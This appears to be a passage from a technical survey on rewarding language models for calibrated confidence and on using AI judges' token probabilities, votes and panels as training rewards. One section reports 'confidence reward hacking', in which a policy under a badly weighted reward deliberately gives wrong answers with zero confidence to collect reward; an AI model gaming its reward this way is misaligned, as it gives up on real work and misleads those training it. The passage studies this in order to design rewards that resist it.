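q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)²

For q = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1.0 or 0.4 earns 0.40. Honesty is therefore optimal for any given answer. The average reward for honesty, q², also rises with q, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

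*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward, written as 2pC − p², from what users need. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the confidence p exceeds a threshold t. A right answer then scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and no answer scores 0. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives pC − p²/2, which is half the RLCR reward.

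Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A policy trained only for correctness had 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would get the same ECE and AUROC. RLCR had almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the correctness-trained policy to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE to 0.34, while the RLCR policy had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

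The calibration transferred only partly to new questions. On six other datasets, the RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone, but it still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. On maths problems, a separate classifier that rated the correctness-trained model's answers was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than the RLCR model was, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier after a short supervised warm-up, but the warm-up lowered accuracy on other kinds of question.

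Rewarding Doubt is closer to evaluation, because training treats the answer the model has written as fixed. The model then states its confidence from 0 to 10, which is rescaled to a probability p. The reward is log p if the answer is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip p slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the logarithm finite. On trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Training also gave a much wider range of confidence scores, most of which had been 8 or above. A probe had an equally low ECE but a lower AUROC of 0.82. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training data, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, the ECE didn't improve, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

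*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to long answers, in which the model rates each sentence from 0 to 10. In one test, which resembles a judge's task, the model receives a finished text and adds only the scores. On biographies, GRPO with a logarithmic reward reduced the calibration error of a Llama 3 model from 24.1 to 4.2 percentage points and raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and factual accuracy from 0.01 to 0.65. Supervised training on the correct scores left the calibration error at 25.8. The logarithmic reward also worked better than linear and quadratic ones. The same model had written the finished texts before this training, so it was not scoring another writer's work.

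### When a policy gains by answering wrongly

Rewarding Doubt can use the logarithmic score alone because its training doesn't change the answers. If one reward trains both the answer and the confidence, a policy can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

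Doubling the squared penalty in RLCR makes the reward gameable. The expected reward for an honest report becomes q − 2q(1 − q) = 2q² − q, which is negative when q is below one half.

| Chance that the policy's best answer is right | Honest reward, single penalty | Honest reward, double penalty | Deliberately wrong answer, stated confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
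| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |

On the hard question in the last row, a policy under the double penalty gets more reward by giving up. Under the single penalty, its best attempt always gets more reward than a deliberate error.

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition. Let f(p) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence p, and g(p) the reward for a wrong one. Honesty is optimal if f rises and g falls with p in the proportion f′(p)/(1 − p) = −g′(p)/p. The honest expected reward then changes with q at the rate f(q) − g(q). This difference must never be negative, or a better answer could get a lower expected reward. The difference grows with q, so it is enough that f ≥ g as p approaches zero. When the squared penalty has weight k, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. The logarithmic score fails at any weight unless the developer clips the confidence,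 because log p has no lower limit.

In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

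These figures are for questions missing some of their source paragraphs. On one set of maths problems, both gameable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the double penalty did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the policy solved only about a third of the time. A bad incentive therefore doesn't always lead to hacking within one run. A policy that gave up would answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 prevented the problem. At that weight, the reward is safe for confidences above 1/203.

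### What self-rating shows about evaluators

An evaluator that reports the probability that a given answer is right can't game its training in this way, because it can't change the answer, so developers can train it with a plain squared or logarithmic score. The problem returns if the evaluator chooses a verdict and the reward depends only on how accurate its confidence in that verdict is. Calling a correct solution "incorrect" with confidence 0 would then earn a perfect score. That reply still converts to the right probability that the solution is correct, which is 1, but a program that used only the verdict would reward the wrong answers.

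*Calibrated Reasoning* trains an evaluator directly with GRPO, scoring the two ratings against correctness labels with cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. As AlphaBet's forecasts showed, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can push such ratings to the extremes, even though the scoring rule is proper.

Under RLCR, a policy that overstates its confidence loses reward on average. A policy trained on an evaluator's stated confidence is not penalized when that confidence is overstated, so good calibration in the self-rating experiments is no evidence that an evaluator would resist reward hacking.

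The experiments show that stated confidence doesn't have to cluster near the top of the scale. Small models trained with labels and a proper scoring rule learned to use much more of the scale and to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as a probe did.

It is less clear how much of this helps a policy learn, because the AUROCs compare answers to different questions. A model can get a good AUROC by recognising which questions are hard, but GRPO removes that information when it subtracts the group's mean. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. An evaluator with the 0.86 AUROC reported in Rewarding Doubt could still rank eight answers to one question poorly, so developers should measure how well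 an evaluator ranks answers to the same prompt.

There is even less on-policy evidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor looked for earlier work that used probability readouts as rewards and found none that measured calibration on the policy's own answers during training. They made that measurement themselves, but for a trained head, so their results don't show how a judge's stated confidence behaves as the policy changes.

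## What do answer-token probabilities add, and where do they mislead?

Landesberg's judge often gave two responses the same round-number score although it could identify the better one. The token probabilities behind a written rating can preserve such differences, but reading them takes slightly more work than extracting a number from text.

### From a verdict prompt to a reward

After a verdict question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a score without upper or lower limit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The program takes the logits of the two allowed tokens and normalises:

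P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)) = σ(z_Yes − z_No)

In the counting example, logits of 21.5 for "Yes" and 18.0 for "No" would give σ(3.5), or 0.97. Other tokens' logits don't affect the result. The program samples nothing, so the same solution gets the same score each time.

This readout is similar to the reward-model head because both use a weighted sum of the final hidden state. The network computes each logit by multiplying that state by a list of weights for the token, so the difference z_Yes − z_No is also a weighted sum of the state. Developers fit the head's weights to labelled answers, while a judge with no training for the task gets its weights for "Yes" and "No" from its general training on text.

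For a rating scale, the program normalises over all the allowed ratings and takes their probability-weighted mean, which is the expected score from the previous section:

score = sum over ratings i of i × P(i)

Here is an invented example in which a judge rates two essays from 1 to 5.

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
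| Second essay | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

If the judge's most likely rating is the reward, both essays get a 4, and a GRPO group of these two essays gives the policy no training signal. Their probability-weighted mean ratings differ by 0.55, so using the mean as the reward makes training favor the first essay. The mean also loses some information, because a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 produces the same 3 as a judge certain of a 3.

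The calculation also works only if every rating is a single token. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o, for which every whole number from 0 to 100 is one token. Some other models split numbers into single digits, so "10" starts with the same token as "1". On a scale from 1 to 10, a program that reads only the first token will then count the highest rating as the lowest.

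### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

Answer-token probabilities were first used in this kind of training as labels for a reward model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a feedback model received a conversation, two replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, for example to choose the less harmful reply. Anthropic's researchers normalised the model's probabilities of (A) and (B) to get a soft label, such as 0.7 and 0.3. They produced 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both sets.

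Soft labels, which keep a probability such as 0.7, led to much better results than hard labels, which would turn it into a 1. The soft labels were fairly well calibrated on a set of test questions, and the researchers suspected that this was why they worked better. However, the feedback model had only been pretrained, and RLHF can damage this kind of calibration.

The strength of a label matters because it determines how far apart the reward-model head learns to score the two replies. If the label for the first reply is p, the training loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) = p, so the best gap between the scores is logit p. That gap is 0.85 for a label of 0.7 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label (0 or 1), no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the scores keep moving apart for as long as training allows.

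In a second version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually stated which reply was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers clamped them, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest endpoint. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

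With clamping at 60%, a label can imply a reward gap of at most 0.41. This keeps the reward model from learning huge gaps from verdicts that may be wrong, but it can't restore the lost gradations, because 0.97 and 0.999 both become 0.60. The evidence for both soft labels and clamping is informal, since the researchers say these choices seemed to give better responses.

### From labels to direct rewards

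*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used the weighted mean to grade summaries and dialogue. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated the written ratings, and that judges gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On news summaries, the weighted mean raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. A second correlation measure favoured GPT-4's unweighted ratings, but Liu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because those ratings contain many ties.

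The G-Eval paper also warns against using its probability-weighted scores as a reward. Its GPT-4 judge gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by professional writers, even where human judges preferred the writers' versions. A policy trained on these scores could drift towards whatever language models already tend to write. Weighting the ratings by probability doesn't correct this bias, because the probabilities contain it too.

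*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses a probability-weighted mean rating as the reward. In its direct RLAIF method, a small PaLM 2 model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. The paper compares this with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same model compares pairs of summaries and its soft labels train a reward model.

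Human raters preferred the direct RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF. When raters compared the two trained policies' summaries, they chose direct RLAIF's 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the starting policy 66% of the time, even though the judge that supplied its reward was the same model as the starting policy.

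This is good evidence that an answer-token readout can train a policy. It is weaker evidence that the readout caused the advantage over ordinary RLAIF, because the answer-token method rated single responses instead of comparing pairs. Ordinary RLAIF also used a separate reward model trained on the starting policy's responses, which became less representative as the policy changed. Training a policy on the written ratings would have isolated the effect of the weighting, but Lee and colleagues did not do this.

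The judges so far had no special training in giving verdicts. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains a verifier to answer the verdict question "Yes" after a right solution and "No" after a wrong one, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The training loss is −log P(Yes) for right solutions and −log P(No) for wrong ones. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, so the verifier minimizes its expected loss by giving its true probability that the solution is right.

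That probability applies to the training data, in which half the solutions were right. If a policy solves 80% of its problems, a solution that the verifier scores at 0.5 has roughly an 80% chance of being right, as long as the policy's solutions otherwise resemble the training data. A developer can correct for this difference in accuracy with the constant b in Platt scaling.

Zhang and colleagues used their scores for best-of-n selection and did not train a policy on them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used a trained verifier's confidence as a soft reward in reinforcement learning on subjects well beyond maths. Its verifier compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, which is easier than judging an answer without one.

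### Does the distribution rank answers better than the written rating?

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's distribution over verdicts was more accurate than its mode, the most likely verdict, in 92 of 120 comparisons. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge scored responses one at a time, scored two together, and chose the better of two, each with and without written reasoning. The test pairs came from MT-Bench and RewardBench, two collections of response pairs with known preferences, and RewardBench's four categories were counted separately. The comparisons share judges and test pairs, so they are not independent.

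When judges scored single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning, using the probability-weighted mean rating instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean favoured the right response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's, adding about 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 7 to Llama's.

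Even on a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 20% of pairs. In a related test with written reasoning, it gave a typical multiple of 5 about 18 times the probability of a neighbouring number. Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which lowers a response's score when the judge gives some probability to much worse ratings. It was more accurate than the plain mean for both models, but only by 0.4 and 0.6 points.

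In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate the better and worse responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings per response. For the most consistent judges, only 70% to 80% of ratings matched the most common rating for that response, and for the least consistent, only 40% to 50% did. Some judges gave the worse responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs. A policy trained on such ratings would receive noise in some groups of responses and no signal in others.

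Girrbach and colleagues then compared written ratings with readouts that need no sampling. One test is especially relevant to GRPO because it compares answers to the same prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts, judges scored responses from 22 models, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between these scores and GPT-5 Mini's ranking.

| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted mean | P(Yes) |
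|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.25 | no usable scores | −0.045 |

The weighted mean was the best of these readouts for the first three judges, and P(Yes) was about as good as the written rating or slightly worse. The last two rows show that a token readout can fail badly even when a model's written ratings are reasonable. Prometheus, which was finetuned to write evaluations in a fixed format, did not follow the new prompts, so the tokens the program looked for had little to do with its assessment.

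Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's failure to poorly calibrated logits. Tokenisation is another possible cause. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so on a scale that ran to 10, a rating of 10 starts with the same token as a rating of 1. That would explain why the correlation was negative and why the same model's P(Yes) worked well. A probe trained on Qwen3's hidden states reached 0.46, so the hidden states contained information that the rating-token probabilities did not reflect.

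### The probability of the solution's own answer

P(Yes) depends on how well the judge answers questions about solutions, which it may do less well than solving problems. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the evaluator read the problem and the working, then averages the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the solution's own final answer, without asking for a verdict. For the counting problem, this is the probability of "400" given everything the policy wrote before it.

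They tested the method on RewardMATH, in which the evaluator has to pick the one right solution out of ten, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. All the readouts in this comparison came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training:

| Readout | Right solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |
| P(Yes) | 16.6% |
| Written rating | 13.3% |
| Perplexity, based on the probability of the solution's text | 2.1% |

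As a readout, the probability of the final answer scored 40.2% with a 32-billion-parameter model. Across eight models, the readout's success had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own ability to solve maths problems. Du and colleagues also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, choosing the pairs in which its confidence differed most. After two rounds of finetuning, the model chose the right solution 38.7% of the time.

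The comparison shows that an untrained P(Yes) from a small model can be only slightly better than guessing on a hard test. Answer-token probabilities have narrower uses, though. They require a short final answer that a program can locate, so they can't grade an essay or a proof. They also measure how well the answer follows from the working, so a wrong solution can score well if it is consistent. If the working ends with "so the total is 380", the evaluator will probably give 380 a high probability as the final answer, whether or not it would have reached 380 itself.

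### Option order

When a judge compares two responses, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. Lee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position twice, which means it chose a different response each time. This happened in 18% of pairs for the large PaLM 2 model, 21% for the small and 56% for the extra-small. In these cases the large model usually chose the first position, while the other two nearly always chose the second.

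The standard correction for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and average the probabilities. If a judge gives a response a 0.9 chance of being better in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65 and the response wins. Averaging the verdicts would give a tie, because each response wins once. Wang and colleagues measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B, using a prompt that allowed ties and asked for reasoning. Taking the most likely verdict in each order before combining them gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while combining the distributions first gave 73.1%.

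Averaging a judge's probabilities over both presentation orders can recover the right winner without recovering the right strength of preference. If the judge's unbiased log-odds for a response are 1 (a probability of 0.73) and position adds or subtracts 3, the two orders give σ(4) = 0.98 and σ(−2) = 0.12, which average to only 0.55. As a soft label for a reward model, 0.55 corresponds to a score gap of 0.2 instead of 1. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.73 if position shifts them by equal and opposite amounts in the two orders.

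Pairwise comparisons also require many more judge runs as groups grow. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 runs, compared with eight for single ratings. Single ratings have no response order to correct for, which is one advantage of the reward in direct RLAIF.

### Wording, overconfidence and access

The judge may split the probability of a verdict across several tokens. If it gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.20 to "yes", 0.10 to "No" and 0.15 to "no", a program that reads only the capitalised forms gets 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, while adding up the variants gives 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. If the program reads only the capitalised forms and the split varies between answers, the reward will vary too, even when the judge's total probabilities for yes and no stay the same. Developers can also start the judge's reply for it. Wang and colleagues did this with the open models when no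 reasoning was required, supplying words such as "Rating A:" so that the next token had to be the rating.

Normalisation can also hide a judge's complete failure to follow the answer format. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.0002 and "No" has 0.0001, the normalised P(Yes) is still 0.67. Recording the total probability of the allowed tokens before normalisation would reveal the problem.

Overconfidence is harder to detect from the probabilities themselves. Matta and colleagues found that the probability of "True" clustered near certainty, and Agnihotri and Kapoor needed Platt scaling to pull their judge's probabilities towards the middle. Girrbach and colleagues found most P(Yes) scores close to 0 or 1. This clustering hardly affected the ranking of pairs, but for most of their judges, P(Yes) matched graded human and GPT-4 ratings less well than the weighted mean did.

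Where an API returns no token probabilities, or only the few largest, developers can estimate them by sampling. GPT-4 offered none when Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, so they sampled 20 ratings for each summary and used the frequencies as estimates. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does the same. In the essay example, 20 samples per essay would estimate the gap of 0.55 with a standard error of about 0.20. That is usually enough to rank the two essays correctly, but not to detect a gap of 0.1 reliably. The judge also has to generate 20 ratings per essay instead of one. Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can read the probabilities directly.

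### What happens after the judge has reasoned

All these corrections assume that the verdict token still carries some of the judge's uncertainty. Once the judge has written "line 4 contains an error, so the solution is wrong", the probability of "No" is close to 1 because "No" is the obvious continuation. The judge might instead have written "every step is valid", but the token probabilities after one chain of reasoning do not include that possibility.

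Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the weighted mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7% with reasoning. Across the tests in which judges gave scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

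Reasoning can also improve a judge's verdicts while making its probabilities worse. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on MT-Bench, reasoning raised its accuracy on pairs with unanimous human labels from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the mean squared error of its probabilities, measured against the average human label on all pairs, rose from 0.101 to 0.136. A developer who only wants to know which response is better would choose the judge that reasons, but it might be the wrong choice for a graded reward.

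Small judges often needed to reason before choosing between two responses. Without reasoning, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning improved agreement with human preferences by up to 1.4 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. A judge that has to answer immediately also cannot check the steps of a long mathematical solution in writing.

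In the counting example, six of eight lines of reasoning ended in a favourable verdict. If the program reads P(Yes) after only one of them, it will probably get a number near 1 or near 0, depending on which one the judge wrote. That number is close to a single vote, so a graded score requires averaging over several lines of reasoning.

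## Do repeated votes give a better estimate?

A judge that reasons before its verdict can vary in two ways between runs, because it may write a different chain of reasoning and may then sample a different verdict. If c stands for a chain of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of a favourable verdict is

P(Yes) = sum over chains c of P(c) × P(Yes | c)

There are too many possible chains to sum over, but a single run of the judge samples a chain with probability P(c) and then outputs "Yes" with probability P(Yes | c), so its overall probability of outputting "Yes" is P(Yes). The fraction of "Yes" verdicts over K independent runs estimates that probability.

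If the judge answers immediately, the sum has only one term, the answer-token probability. Votes estimate this probability only at temperature 1, because the temperature divides the logits before sampling. In the counting example, the logits of "Yes" and "No" differ by 3.5. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference to 7, so the judge votes "Yes" 99.9% of the time instead of 97%. At temperature 0, all the votes are the same.

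### The noise in eight votes

Let p be the judge's overall probability of a favourable verdict. With K votes, the vote frequency has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K, and it can take only K + 1 values. With eight votes and p = 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so scores of 5/8 and 7/8 are common. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 75 votes.

Near the top of the scale, ties are a bigger problem. Suppose the judge approves one answer 95% of the time and another 98% of the time. Both get eight votes out of eight in about 56% of draws (0.95⁸ × 0.98⁸). Ties at lower scores bring the total to 60%. The better answer wins in 29% of draws, and the worse one in 10%.

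The program can reduce the noise by averaging the probability of "Yes" after each chain instead of counting verdicts. Zhang and colleagues did this with a version of their trained verifier that reasons before answering. Averaging removes the randomness of the final token but keeps that of the chains. Suppose three quarters of a judge's chains end with a 0.98 probability of "Yes" and the rest with 0.04. The variance of a single vote is then 0.19, of which the final token contributes only 0.024, so averaging probabilities reduces the variance by about 13%. It also breaks many ties, because chains that end at 0.98 and 0.995 now count differently.

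### One vote is already unbiased

A single verdict, scored 1 or 0, equals the judge's approval probability p on average. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the update is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value is the same with one vote per answer as with eight. More votes reduce the variance of the update but leave its bias unchanged. If a judge approves a certain wrong solution 90% of the time, the average of a thousand votes will be very close to 0.9.

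Training also averages over many prompts, which removes much of the noise even with one vote per answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) proves that if each correctness label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The paper also measures updates for a small Qwen model on 636 maths problems, using the cosine between the expected update and the one from true labels (1 means the same direction). With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the cosine was 1.01, which is above 1 because of sampling error. It fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. With 31% flipped by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

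Random votes resemble the random flips to the extent that the judge is equally likely to err on every answer. If the judge errs more often on long answers, for example, that part of its error acts like the rule, and extra votes can't remove it.

Extra votes matter more when a single decision depends on the score, as in best-of-n sampling. They also matter if the reward is the logarithm of the vote frequency, which is undefined when an answer gets no favourable votes. If each vote is favourable with probability p = 0.75, that happens 25% of the time with one vote and almost never with eight.

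Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the benefit of extra votes. In a group of eight equally good answers, each with p = 0.97, one vote per answer gives equal scores 78% of the time, which correctly leaves the policy unchanged. Eight votes per answer give equal scores only 14% of the time. Otherwise, the scores differ only by noise, which the division amplifies, so extra votes are safer without the division.

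### How many votes pay off

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed DeepSeek-GRM, an evaluator with 27 billion parameters, for repeated sampling. They used reinforcement learning to train it to write its own principles for a prompt, criticise the responses against them, and score each response from 1 to 10. The final reward is the sum of a response's scores over k runs, so eight runs allow 73 different rewards, compared with nine for eight yes/no votes. The sum also has k times the range of a single score, which makes the update larger unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

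These are the average scores on four benchmarks of response quality:

| Method | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 1 | 69.9 |
| Random sampling | 1 | 67.9 |
| Sum of scores | 8 | 70.6 |
| Sum of scores | 32 | 71.0 |
| Sum of scores from the better half of the runs | 8 | 72.0 |
| Sum of scores from the better half of the runs | 32 | 72.8 |

Eight runs score 2.7 points higher than one random run, but only 0.7 points higher than one run that always takes the most likely token, and they use eight times the computation. Selecting the better half of the runs helped more than quadrupling their number, but it requires a second reward model, trained to recognise correct critiques. On one of the benchmarks, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter model about matched a single run of a 671-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues measured these gains in ranking fixed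 responses and left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work.

Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 chains by default. On grade-school maths, averaging two chains was enough to beat the single most likely chain. One wrong algebra solution, with an error in simplifying an expression, got an average score of 0.438. Some chains evidently detected the error and others didn't, so a single chain could have given the solution a score near 1.

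More recent models also gain most from the first few votes. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from 1 to 10, with reasoning switched off. Averaging eight scores per response raised the share of prompts on which the best response won from 71.7% to 81.5%, and most of that gain came from the first three scores. The cost rose only fivefold because the API charged for the input once. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained 14.4 percentage points from eight scores and reached 79.2%, at only 1.2 times the cost of a single score from the full model.

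Part of this gain depends on how Lail and Markham treated ties. They counted every tie for first place as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. Breaking ties at random could have raised the single-score result to as much as 81.9%. For a training reward, though, a real distinction between answers that would otherwise tie is more useful than a random choice.

Other tests also show diminishing returns. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three votes raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven votes did no better overall. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often fewer votes gave the same verdict as the majority of 50. One vote matched that majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. This measures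 stability, so a judge that is consistently wrong could still score well.

### When the votes share an error

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every item, the majority of nine votes will be right 98% of the time. If it is always right on 80% of the items and always wrong on the rest, voting doesn't help. Two votes per item are enough to distinguish these cases, because both votes are right on 64% of items in the first case and on 80% in the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses this idea to derive upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of any number of votes. A developer with some labelled answers can therefore check whether voting is worthwhile before adopting it.

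Real judges usually fall between these extremes. All the votes come from the same weights, so some mistakes recur in every run. Lail and Markham tried to predict a judge's errors from the variance of its repeated scores and got an AUROC of only 0.60.

Collecting verdicts on more responses doesn't remove such errors either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes showed a stable preference. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, at every number of verdicts tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, failed on only one, and a majority vote of five judges failed on three.

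### Panels of different models

A panel of different models helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If n judges have equally variable errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as noisy as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges a developer adds, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right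 on 72.0% of all questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. However, a developer needs labelled data to identify the best judge, and a panel may still beat a judge chosen without such data.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that stronger judges shared more of their errors. Their panels chose between two responses in 400 pairs:

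| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Although the three strongest models come from different companies, their combined votes were equivalent to little more than one independent judge's. Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, because the two groups' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models on this dataset, but more accurate on a second dataset about safety.

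Using a panel's average as the reward would dilute a preference that only one member has, such as a liking for bullet points, but not a preference that all the members share. It also requires running every member on each answer.

### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

A related method uses no judge. The policy writes many solutions to a problem, a program finds the most common final answer, and every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1. Test-time reinforcement learning uses this method to train a model on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. Wilson and colleagues report that this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 maths problems.

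According to Wilson and colleagues, a model can improve on its own majority answers because one update combines many problems. In their experiments, mistaken majorities pushed the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while correct ones reinforced each other. On 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the update still increased the expected reward under the true labels in 82% of cases. After 20 steps, training on majority rewards had raised the accuracy of majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels had raised it to 84.5%.

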